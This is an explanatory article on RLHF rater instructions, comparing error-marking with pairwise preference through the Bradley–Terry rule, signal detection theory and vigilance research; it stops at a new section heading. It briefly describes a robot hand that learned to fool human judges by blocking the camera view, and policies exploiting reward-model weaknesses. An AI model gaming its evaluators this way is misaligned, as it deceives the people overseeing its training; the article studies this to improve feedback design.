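# Asking Raters to Find Errors or to Choose the Better Answer

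## Two questions for raters, and how the answers train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, which it learns to do by predicting the next piece across an enormous amount of existing writing. Prediction alone does not make it good at answering questions, so developers hire people, called raters, to judge its answers, and use the judgements to train the model to give the kind of answers they approved. Studies also call raters annotators, labellers or crowdworkers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) dates the standard form of the method to 2017. The method is still in use, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists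 "preference selection" among the jobs the company uses crowd workers for.

Whoever writes the instructions can ask raters to find what is wrong with an answer or to say which of two answers is better. The two requests appear to produce the same information, and for a long time few people checked whether they do. Casper and colleagues called the choice of instructions arbitrary and reported in 2023 that no public research had looked into its effects.

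### From a rater's judgement to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. People first write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to copy them. But good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities like tone or caution there is no single correct answer to copy. Judging answers is easier than writing them, so the developers then sample several answers to the same prompt from the model, show them to a rater and record the rater's label.

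The developers then use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs the score. Finally, the developers train the original model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model now scores answers in place of the raters, and it has had no chance to learn whatever they systematically overlooked.

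A label is a choice and a reward is a number, so the developers need a rule that connects the two. The common one is the Bradley–Terry rule, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, with rewards r_A and r_B, and P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability that a rater picks A is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if r_A is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Conversely, if raters pick A three times out of four, the implied difference in reward is about 1.1. Developers train the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

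The rule depends only on the difference between the rewards. Adding 100 to both leaves every probability the same, which is why Liu and colleagues stress that paired choices can reveal only relative rewards. Because these rewards have no zero point, a reward model trained this way cannot show whether both answers were bad or both were fine. Lambert makes the same point about the data in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, noting that the chosen answer is often just the better of those shown, and that all of them may be wrong.

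A single choice also provides very little information. Liu and colleagues use a pair of answers from a public dataset, in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One answer gave only the name Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions change and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, which was correct, longer and more cautious, but the label does not record which of these differences mattered.

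In the last stage, the developers train the policy to maximise reward minus a penalty. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's spread of answers has moved from that of the model it started as. A larger τ keeps the policy closer to that starting model. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards odd answers that exploit a weakness in the reward model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and fit the policy to the choices directly, but they rely on the same Bradley–Terry rule.

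### The two instructions

A preference question asks raters which of two answers is better overall. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) published its instructions for this kind of question in full. Raters read a request and two responses, and were told, "Your task is to decide which response is better." The instructions suggested considering helpfulness, natural language, accuracy and the rater's own taste, but left the verdict to the rater's judgement and preference. Raters used one of four buttons to mark either response as better or slightly better. For training, the researchers collapsed these four options into two.

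A worked example in that guideline shows the missing zero point. The request is to change the first verb of "I love surfing" to a synonym. One response changes "love" to "hate", and the other is a fragment about surfing tomorrow morning. Under the guideline, neither is correct, but raters should choose the first because it at least changes the verb.

Preference questions of this kind are still common practice, according to Lambert, who says developers have made less use of marks on individual parts of an answer. Nobody outside the companies that build the latest models knows how much of their preference data comes from people and how much from other AI systems. In a recent example, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale. Ten of them repeated the task three days later and favoured the same answer in only 68.0%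 of 75 comparisons, though this is a small sample.

Some of the inconsistency in ratings may arise because the question is so open. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that RLHF assumes a rater has a preference and the task captures it. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. They accept that the assumption probably holds where one answer is clearly better, as in much ordinary rating work. It is less reliable where the answers are close or the topic is a matter of values.

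A fault-finding question is an instruction to find, mark or count what is wrong with an answer. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave raters a question, some Wikipedia passages, a human-written reference answer and a model's answer. The instruction reads: "Highlight each span in the model prediction that contains one of the following errors." The listed errors are irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and facts that the passages contradict or do not support. Each highlighted span, with its error type, is an error mark.

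Omissions need separate treatment because raters can't highlight text that isn't there. Wu and colleagues had raters point to the sentences in the Wikipedia passages that the answer should have used. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reproduces an instruction for judging translations in which raters mark an omission by clicking on an added dummy word, "[MISSING]". They also grade each error as minor (the style could be better) or major (the meaning has seriously changed).

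Error marks train a reward model differently. Wu and colleagues split each answer into sentences and labelled a sentence "has error" if a rater had marked a factual error in it, and "no error" otherwise. A reward model learned to predict that label, so the policy could receive a reward or a penalty at the end of every sentence instead of one score for the whole answer. A second reward model did the same for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, on shorter stretches of text. A third scored the completeness of the whole answer, but it learned from pairs of answers under the Bradley–Terry rule, so the system did not rely on error marks alone. The researchers added the three rewards together, choosing weights of 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for each of the others. Different weights would produce a different policy from the same ratings.

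### Three differences that usually come together

The marking task differs from the AlpacaFarm task in three ways: raters look for faults rather than the better answer, see one answer rather than two, and mark passages rather than make a single choice. These features don't have to go together. A rater could read one answer and highlight its best passages, or read two and click on the one with more errors.

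| Task | What raters look for | Answers judged at a time | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, marking | Faults | One | Marked passages, each with a type |
| Wu and colleagues, comparing | Faults | Two | A single choice, ties allowed |
| Dubois and colleagues | The better answer overall | Two | A single choice |

The middle row is the comparison group that Wu and colleagues set up for their own method. These raters chose between answers, as in a standard preference condition, but the researchers told them to choose "based on all errors they can find", without marking any. If a model trained on the marks beats a model trained on the choices, the difference comes from the form of the feedback or from how the researchers turned it into rewards. Both groups looked for errors, so the comparison can't show whether asking raters what is bad works better than asking what is good.

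Other studies hold different things fixed. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group answer yes or no to a list of error types and another give a quality score from 1 to 5. Both groups saw two answers at a time. A study that varies all three differences at once can help a developer choose the combination that works better, but it can't show that the wording alone caused the improvement.

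Raters can also have different amounts of time and reference material. The AlpacaFarm raters had no source text to check facts against, and the researchers expected each comparison to take no more than about a minute. Raters for Wu and colleagues could consult the passages and spent about six minutes on a question in either task. The second group would likely catch more errors, whatever the instruction.

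### Three answers to one question

The data of Wu and colleagues include the question of who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, which is slightly awkward because the office changed hands that July. Their starting model got part of the answer wrong by giving Arthur Meighen a single term from 1920 to 1926. Meighen left office in December 1921 and returned for a few months in 1926. Three invented answers, built around that mistake, show which differences a label has to capture.

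Answer A makes six specific claims in the same confident tone, and the last one is false. The claims are that Robert Borden was prime minister when the year began, that he retired in July, that Arthur Meighen succeeded him, that Meighen was the ninth prime minister, that Meighen sat for a Manitoba constituency, and that he then held office without a break until 1926.

Answer B claims that the office changed hands during the year and that both men led the Conservative party. Both claims are true, but the reader still does not know who was prime minister.

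Answer C makes A's six claims, but adds to the last one that the date is uncertain and needs checking.

| Answer | True claims stated as fact | False claims stated as fact | Claims marked as uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 1 |

An answer is truthful if its claims are true and its stated confidence fits the evidence. C is truthful if it is read as offering 1926 only as a possibility. A is not truthful, even though most of it is right. An answer is evasive if it avoids error or blame by withholding content that the model could properly have given. B is evasive if the model could have given the two names correctly, but a rater cannot tell from B whether it could.

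Abstaining means answering "I don't know." This is the right reply if the model lacks the knowledge, but if the model has it, abstaining is evasive too. A hedged answer still makes the claim but expresses some doubt about it. C hedges one of its six claims. If it had hedged all six, it would have expressed less confidence in the other five than the evidence supports.

These are easy to confuse. A scoring prompt in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) counts both "probably" and an outright refusal as indicators of uncertainty. It gives three points out of five both for "I don't know" and for a confident answer with minor errors. On that scale, A could get the same score as a model that had said nothing about Canada.

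The distinction matters in practice. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions without reference material, and so gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Models' hedges are also not yet as reliable as the one in C. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers in its tests had no hedge, as in A. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but a reader who used hedges to sort right answers from wrong would have done only a little better than chance.

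If raters count the false claims stated as fact in each of the three answers, A gets one fault and B and C get none. Training on that count would push the policy away from A but wouldn't favor C over B. With a fuller instruction, like the one from Wu and colleagues, raters would also mark B down for leaving out the names. But that instruction has no rule for hedged claims, so a literal-minded rater might well mark the 1926 date in C as an error too. If only factual errors counted, A and C would then tie, and B would come out ahead.

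If raters give an overall preference, they may choose A. It is more informative than B and more confident than C, and a rater who does not know when Meighen left office will see nothing wrong with it. If raters pick A over C 60% of the time, A's reward under the Bradley–Terry rule is about 0.4 higher than C's, and training moves the policy towards A's confident mistake.

Some evidence for this worry comes from reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers and had five reward models score them. A good reward model should rank a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged wrong one, but all five tended to do the reverse. Their accuracy at picking right answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. This evidence about A and C is indirect, since the hedge covered the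 entire answer and no human raters took part. Human raters would not necessarily prefer A. The user who asked about South Africa preferred the cautious answer, and Casper and colleagues note that raters who select text to satisfy a constraint can come to favour evasive answers, which would help B.

Neither label, then, picks out C by default. Which label would teach a model to produce it?

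## Why detecting an error and comparing two answers measure different things

A label can steer a model towards C only if it reflects the wrong date in A. Whether it does depends partly on how well the rater can tell a wrong date from a right one, and partly on how sure the rater wants to be before calling something wrong. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as how people detect faint tones. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses, including lie detection, medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and factory inspection.

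### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a rater reads sentences one at a time and marks each one they think contains an error. Marking a faulty sentence is a hit, and leaving it unmarked is a miss. Marking a sound sentence is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of faulty sentences marked, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound sentences marked.

The theory assumes that every sentence arouses some degree of suspicion. Faulty sentences arouse more on average, but some true sentences look odd and some false ones look fine. The rater marks a sentence when suspicion passes a cut-off, the criterion. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve for sound sentences and another bell curve, equally wide but further along the scale, for faulty ones. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, or c, is the distance of the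 cut-off from the midpoint between the peaks. Then:

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. A positive c means the rater wants more evidence before marking anything.

A rater with d′ = 1 has a modest ability to tell faulty sentences from sound ones. At c = 0, this rater marks 69% of faulty sentences and 31% of sound ones, and so judges about 69% of sentences correctly. At c = 1, the same rater marks 31% of faulty sentences and 7% of sound ones. The hit rate falls by more than half, although the rater is just as good at telling the two kinds of sentence apart.

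This is why a count of the errors that raters find is hard to interpret by itself. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that in studies of attention, a falling hit rate can come from lower sensitivity or a higher criterion, and that the false-alarm rate is needed to tell which. Researchers calculate sensitivity by converting both rates to positions on the bell curve and subtracting: d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate). A rater who marks 84% of faulty sentences and 50% of sound ones has a d′ of 1 − 0 = 1, the same as before, and a criterion of −0.5.

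The wording of an instruction can change the criterion without changing sensitivity. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on jury instructions in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. An instruction to find errors could easily affect raters in the same way. They would mark more errors, and a developer who looked only at that count would think they had become better at finding them.

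### Why most marks can be wrong

The share of marks that are correct also depends on prevalence, the share of sentences that are faulty. Suppose a rater with d′ = 1 reads 1,000 sentences, of which 50 (5%) are faulty.

| Criterion | Faulty sentences marked (of 50) | Sound sentences marked (of 950) | Share of marks that are right | Share of faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = −1 | 47 | 657 | 7% | 7% |
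| c = 0 | 35 | 293 | 11% | 31% |
| c = 1 | 15 | 63 | 20% | 69% |
| c = 2 | 3 | 6 | 36% | 93% |

At c = 0, only about 11% of the reported faults are real. The rater is right about most sentences, but there are 19 sound sentences for every faulty one, so even a moderate false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits. Raising the criterion to 1 increases the share of real faults to about 20%, but the rater then misses 69% of them. No criterion reduces both false alarms and misses. That requires a higher d′, which might come from better raters, more time or a source to check against.

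Paying raters for overall accuracy would not help either, because a rater who never marks anything judges 95% of these sentences correctly. With d′ = 1, accuracy is highest at a criterion of about 2.9, where a rater would find fewer than one fault in a hundred. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that people tend to shift their criterion in this direction when faults are rare.

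Developers can turn raters' marks into sentence labels, as Wu and colleagues did for factual errors. A reward model trained on these labels learns to predict how likely a rater is to mark a sentence, not how likely the sentence is to be false. In the best case, raters' mistakes are random and the reward model has enough data to distinguish faulty sentences from sound ones. At c = 0, it would then predict a 69% chance of a mark for a faulty sentence and a 31% chance for a sound one. It would rank the faulty sentence as more likely to be marked, which is correct, even though 89% of the marks were wrong, because the false alarms are spread over many sound sentences.

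At c = 1 the two predictions fall to 31% and 7%. The ranking is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 24. Both predictions are also now below 50%, so if the developers used the reward model to classify any sentence with less than a 50% chance of a mark as clean, they would classify every sentence as clean.

Mistakes that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones. If raters' false alarms cluster on hedged claims or unfamiliar names, the reward model learns to penalize hedges and unfamiliar names, and more labels from the same raters reinforce this. If their misses cluster on confidently stated dates, the model learns not to penalize those dates, which is wrong for answer A.

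### What a comparison gains

Now show the rater two sentences, one faulty and one sound, and ask which is the faulty one. The rater only has to pick the more suspicious of the two, so no cut-off is involved. The difference in suspicion between them averages d′. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of the two sentences add up. The chance of a correct choice is therefore:

accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

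When d′ = 1, a rater choosing between two sentences is right about 76% of the time, while an unbiased rater judging one sentence at a time is right about 69% of the time. When d′ = 2, the figures are about 92% and 84%.

Some of that advantage comes from the set-up. The rater sees two sentences and knows that exactly one is faulty, but ordinary rating work offers no such guarantee. If 5% of sentences are faulty and the pairs are random, only 9.5% of pairs contain one faulty and one sound sentence, and in 90% both are sound. Whole answers have more chances for error. If each answer makes six claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being false, 39% of pairs would have an error in just one answer, 7% would have errors in both and 54% would have none. When neither answer has an error, raters still have to choose, and they base the choice on something else.

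More importantly, a rater's strictness largely cancels out in paired choice. If two raters both have d′ = 1, a strict one with a criterion of −0.5 marks 84% of faulty sentences and 50% of sound ones, while a lenient one with a criterion of 1 marks 31% and 7%. The lenient rater marks faulty sentences less often than the strict rater marks sound ones, so in a pooled dataset a mark may depend more on the rater than on the sentence. In paired choice, both raters are right 76% of the time, because each is equally strict with both sentences. A developer who employs hundreds of raters and can't calibrate each of them has a good reason to prefer comparisons.

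Stanislaw and Todorov describe the same problem among radiologists in the 1940s, who were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-rays differently. Researchers traced part of the disagreement to different criteria for calling an image abnormal. The remedy was to have radiologists check every image with a low criterion, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one. Developers could ask raters to do the same, though it takes two readings.

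Raters comparing two items also tend to favour one position, either first or second. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) reanalysed published experiments in which people said which of two intervals contained a signal, and found strong and widespread order effects. The paper treats these effects as a refutation of the standard model behind the √2 formula, so the 76% is best read as an idealised figure. Suppose that a rater with d′ = 1 is biased towards the first answer as strongly as a fault in the second would sway them. Their accuracy would be 92% when the better answer comes first and 50% when it comes second, or 71% on average. Shuffling the order stops the bias from favouring one model's answers, but it doesn't restore the lost accuracy.

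Forced choices can also be a slow way to collect information. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) cites perception experiments in which yes/no estimates varied only about 25–50% as much as forced-choice estimates from the same number of trials. One reason is that a person who detects nothing still gets about half the forced choices right by guessing.

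### What a comparison loses

The subtraction that removes a rater's strictness also removes the effect of anything else the two answers have in common. Suppose A and C both put Meighen's constituency in Ontario instead of Manitoba. A rater who spots the error thinks less of both answers by the same amount, so the label is the same as it would be if neither answer contained the error.

A model that has learned something false will tend to repeat it, so both answers in a pair will often contain the same error, and choosing between them won't reveal it. If 95% of a model's answers to a question contain the false claim, only 9.5% of random pairs will include one answer with the claim and one without it. That share shrinks further if the model repeats the claim even more consistently. A rater who checks answers one at a time, with d′ = 1 and c = 0, would mark the false claim in about 66% of all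 the answers.

Allowing ties does not show whether the answers contain errors, because a rater can call two answers equal when both are good or when both are bad. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) allowed ties but dropped the tied pairs before training a reward model on the raters' choices, since the training rule could not use them. One rater, the AI model GPT-3.5-Turbo, called 47% of its pairs equal.

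A fault count can be zero, meaning the rater found no faults in the answer, while a comparison only shows which answer the rater preferred. A zero from a lenient rater is weaker evidence that the answer has no faults than a zero from a strict rater.

A single choice also doesn't record how much better the chosen answer was. Casper and colleagues give an example in which raters always see that option A is worth 1. They recognise that option B is worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merit in the other 60% and value it at 0. They therefore choose A 60% of the time, even though their own estimates average 4 for B and 1 for A. The same problem arises when few raters can recognise a serious error. Most choose the answer that contains it, and the few who see how serious it is get only one vote each.

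### One choice, several reasons

A weighted sum is a simple way to model how raters trade accuracy against information, tone and length when they answer a preference question:

u = 0.5K + 0.1H − 2E + s

Here u is how much a rater likes an answer. K is the number of claims stated as fact that the rater believes, H is the number of hedged claims, E is the number of errors the rater recognises, and s covers style and length. The weights are invented for illustration. The rater chooses one answer over another with probability σ(difference in u), as in the Bradley–Terry rule.

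With s set to zero, the three answers about Canada get these values:

| Answer | Rater who misses the wrong date | Rater who recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| A (five true claims, one false) | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| B (two true claims, no names) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C (five true claims, one hedged) | 2.6 | 2.6 |

A rater who misses the error believes all six of A's claims and picks A over C 60% of the time. A rater who recognises the error picks C over A 89% of the time. With these weights, C wins most comparisons with A if more than about a fifth of raters recognise the error. So a preference question can favour the truthful answer even when most raters miss the error, if those who recognise it care enough about it.

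Now suppose that another rater recognises the error but likes A's brisk, confident style so much that s is 2.5 for A and zero for C. A's value rises to 3.0, and this rater also picks A over C 60% of the time. The first rater didn't know about the error and the second chose A despite it, but their labels are the same, so a model learns the same reward from them. A developer would want to tell the two cases apart, because a reference book would help the first rater but not the second. Researchers can estimate the weights from many varied pairs if someone has separately recorded each answer's errors, hedges and length, but the choices alone don't contain that information.

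Bansal and colleagues provide some evidence that real raters shift the weight they give to different aspects of quality. They had raters score single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of the same answers. For 500 pairs, the scores and the choices agreed only 41% of the time, but most of the disagreements involved a tie under one method and a winner under the other. Outright reversals made up 14%. The researchers found that the answers in inconsistent pairs were closer in quality, and they suspect that raters then base their judgment on one aspect of quality. In one example, the people who compared the answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored them separately marked the dense answer down for its density and for not following the instructions.

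Both groups judged overall quality, so the study doesn't compare fault-finding with preference. It also doesn't support the idea that raters simply reward length, since the chosen and rejected answers had about the same average length. However, all the answers were short, capped at 128 tokens (roughly 100 words).

### Where the theory fits text badly

Signal detection theory was built for cases like a tone that is either present or absent. An answer can contain several errors, so asking raters only whether the whole answer contains an error is almost useless. Suppose a rater checks six claims independently with d′ = 1 and c = 0. The rater will mark at least one claim in 89% of answers with no errors and in 95% of answers with one error. In some of that 95%, the rater will have marked a true claim and missed the false one. Having raters mark individual passages avoids this confusion, but they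 then have to agree on where an error begins and ends.

Errors also differ in how easy they are to notice, and the most noticeable errors aren't always the most important. Suppose raters choose between answers only by the errors they notice, and an obvious misspelling has a d′ of 3 while a subtly false date has a d′ of 0.5. Raters would pick an answer without the misspelling over one with it 98% of the time, but would pick an answer without the false date over one with it only 64% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, those rates imply reward gaps of about 4.1 for the misspelling and 0.6 for the false date. The reward model would penalize the misspelling about seven times as much because it is easier to notice. Marking errors without weighting them has a milder form of the same problem, and asking raters to grade severity helps only with the errors they find.

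This variety also makes it doubtful that the two bell curves are equally wide, an assumption Stanislaw and Todorov call particularly suspect. Faulty sentences range from the absurd to the undetectable, so their curve is probably wider. If it is, d′ changes with the criterion and no longer measures sensitivity alone. A better method is to ask raters how confident they are that a sentence is faulty, on a scale such as 1 to 6. Each step acts as a separate criterion, so researchers can plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every step. The area under the resulting curve measures sensitivity without assuming equal widths. In theory, it also equals the share of pairs in which the same rater would choose correctly, so these ratings could provide much of what comparisons offer.

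The most serious problem is an error that a rater can't detect by reading. To someone who knows nothing about Canadian history, "until 1926" looks no more suspicious in A than a correct date would, so d′ is zero and the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate at every criterion. A rater who becomes stricter, moving from c = 0 to c = −1, marks 84% of the false dates instead of 50%, but also 84% of the true ones. If 5% of the dates are false, 5% of the marks will be right at either setting. A paired choice is also no better than chance, since Φ(0) is 50%.

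A rater who relies on tone could even do worse than chance when comparing two answers. If false claims come in confident prose and true ones with hedges, this rater will find the true claims more suspicious. With a d′ of −0.5, the rater would identify the faulty item in only 36% of pairs. Casper and colleagues describe a similar failure in robotics, where people judged from flat images whether a robotic hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which the judges couldn't distinguish from grasping. A second camera might have solved this, though stricter judging would not have. For the date in A, a list of Canadian prime ministers would serve the same purpose as the second camera.

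## What research on inspection and vigilance shows

A list of prime ministers helps a rater only if they stop at the date and look it up. People often overlook faults they could easily recognise, and psychologists have studied why since the 1940s. Participants in their studies watched displays, inspected machine parts or searched X-ray images, and had to report anything wrong. The research therefore shows how people handle fault-finding questions, although little of it involved text.

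### Watching for a long time

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study lapses of attention among radar operators. In the clock test he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps and reported each time it jumped two steps at once. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half hour and a little further over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on it. Mackworth could reduce or even remove the decline with a half-hour break, an interrupting telephone call or feedback on people's performance, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

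Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals over time. In the 1960s Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the misses to a rising criterion, meaning that people needed more evidence before reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague measured a fall in sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals. A 1995 meta-analysis led by Judi See supported the sensitivity explanation, finding a fall in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. But a rising criterion can look like lost sensitivity when people make almost no false alarms, because the hit rate falls while the false-alarm rate has almost no room to fall.

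Thomson and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a task where people responded whenever a word named a four-legged animal. Most of the other words named everyday objects, but one group also saw occasional animals without four legs, which are easier to confuse with the targets. When the researchers counted all responses, sensitivity seemed to decline in both groups. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the other animals, the criterion still rose but sensitivity held steady. Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts of this kind, but they think dismissing them all goes too far. They also describe a large dataset in which a later analysis explained the apparent loss of sensitivity by lapses, when people failed to respond.

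Developers need different fixes for these causes. A rater with a higher criterion may have noticed the suspicious date but not marked it as an error, while a rater whose attention lapsed didn't notice it. In both cases, the sentence is recorded as correct in the training data.

The decrement may be weaker when people read answers, because an answer stays on the screen, while the pointer's double jump is over in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance tasks and medical screening, where experts look at each image until they choose to move on. By 1971, Broadbent had concluded that signals that stay visible produce no decrement. A tired rater can still miss errors by skimming, much as an observer can miss a signal by looking away from a dial.

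### Inspecting parts

Factory inspection is closer to the rater's task, because the part stays in front of the inspector. In See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors checked 140 parts of the kind used in nuclear weapons for eight types of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly better than the industry average of 80%, but also 35% of the acceptable ones. A single inspector with these rates would have a d′ of about 1.4 and a criterion of about −0.3. At a defect rate of 5%, about 89% of the parts they rejected would be acceptable.

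In addition, See tested whether inspectors' confidence ratings could guide repeated inspections, and found that this was neither an effective nor an efficient way to improve accuracy. This is discouraging for the two-stage remedy tried with radiologists in the 1940s, at least for this kind of work.

*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, puts typical error rates at 20% to 30%, with misses much more common than false alarms. It divides inspection into searching for a suspicious spot and deciding whether it is a fault, and describes search as the weaker step. Checking a long answer involves the same two steps. A rater may consider the date 1926 and wrongly accept it, or may never consider it. A reference list helps only if the rater considers the date.

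### When faults are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on rare targets in 2005, using a simulated baggage search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The targets were equally easy to see in both conditions.

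Two changes in behaviour seem to produce the rise in misses. People stop searching sooner, and they want more evidence before they report a target. The second change, a higher criterion, could account for Wolfe's figures by itself. If sensitivity stayed constant, raising the criterion by about 0.95 would increase misses from 7% to 30%. If the false-alarm rate on empty images also started at 7%, it would fall below 1%.

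Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a low-prevalence condition, with targets on 1–30% of trials, and a condition with targets on roughly half. They measured the change in criterion as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations so that studies with different tasks can be compared. The average was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), a very large effect by the usual standards of psychology. The minus sign means that the criterion was higher when targets were rare. For sensitivity, g was 0.13 and not reliably different from zero.

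The true shift is probably somewhat smaller. The smaller, less precise studies reported larger shifts, as would be expected if journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the about 140 comparisons that met their criteria. The direction of the effect is still hard to doubt, because they expect a new study to find a g between −3.50 and −0.10, a wide range but entirely below zero. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists.

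The shift was larger, by about 0.97, when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, and people come to expect nothing. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the effect in workplaces where nobody tells inspectors how they did. The same caution applies to raters, who can't get feedback on every mark unless someone already knows where the errors are.

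### When the idea of a fault widens

Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, describe experiments by Levari and colleagues. People saw coloured dots one at a time, on a scale from blue to purple, and said whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end. As the researchers made those dots rarer, people called more of the in-between dots blue. The same happened with threatening faces and with scientific proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, people judged more of the ambiguous ones unethical.

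This is prevalence-induced concept change, which in signal detection terms is a fall in the criterion. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a person who keeps answering "no" and gets no feedback can conclude either that targets are rare or that they have been saying "no" too often. Someone who suspects the second will start to say "yes" to milder cases.

The two effects would lead raters to make opposite mistakes as language models improve. If raters behave like baggage screeners, they will miss more of the remaining errors, but if they behave like the people judging proposals, they will mark sentences they would once have accepted.

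Either shift would mislead a developer about how much a model has improved. Suppose a model improves from 200 faulty sentences per 1,000 to 50, and raters have a d′ of 1.5. The sizes of the two shifts below are invented.

| Situation | Faulty sentences | Faulty sentences marked | Sound sentences marked | Total marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement, c = 0 | 200 | 155 | 181 | 336 |
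| After, criterion unchanged | 50 | 39 | 215 | 254 |
| After, criterion rises to 0.75 | 50 | 25 | 63 | 88 |
| After, criterion falls to −0.3 | 50 | 43 | 310 | 353 |

In the last row, the model has a quarter as many faults as before, but raters mark slightly more sentences. A developer who watched only the total number of marked sentences would conclude that the work had achieved nothing. A policy trained on those marks would also learn to avoid a lot of sound text. In the third row, raters miss half the faults instead of 23%, but a developer couldn't tell this from the total, which falls about as much as the real number of faults.

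Lyu and colleagues sort the evidence by what people know, which helps predict which effect a developer should expect. With feedback on each trial, people report rare targets less readily in almost every kind of task. The same happens without feedback if they know that targets are rare, as medical staff usually do. People most reliably widen their concept of a target when they have no feedback, don't know how common the targets are and have no clear standard to apply, as when they judge whether a color is blue or purple rather than whether a letter is a T or an L.

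Lyu and colleagues tested an intermediate case, asking people to pick out cancerous "blast" cells among normal white blood cells. They analysed data from 25 novices and 21 people with medical experience, and cut the share of blast cells from 50% to 20% partway through. With feedback, both groups raised their criterion, the experienced group by less. Without feedback, neither group changed reliably. Among novices who had not yet received any feedback, the average criterion moved from 0.04 to −0.09. That is the direction of concept change, but it could easily be chance. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online experiment with skin lesions, also found that the criterion rose with feedback and shifted weakly and unreliably the other way without it.

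Concept change looks like the more fragile of the two effects, and the kind of error probably matters more than the setting. The end of Meighen's term has a correct date, which a rater with a source can check. Whether a phrase is "irrelevant", "misleading" or "too confident" is more a matter of judgment, like whether a color counts as "blue". As answers improve, raters could miss a larger share of false dates and object to more harmless phrases. Telling them that errors are now rare might stop them from objecting to harmless phrases, but it would tend to make them miss even more false dates.

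Habits formed at one error rate can also persist at another. In the blood cell study, novices who began with feedback had a criterion of about 0.9 throughout the 120 trials of the next block, even though half the cells were blast cells again and the feedback had stopped. A rater who moves from a polished model to a rough one may also keep a high criterion.

### Stopping after the first find

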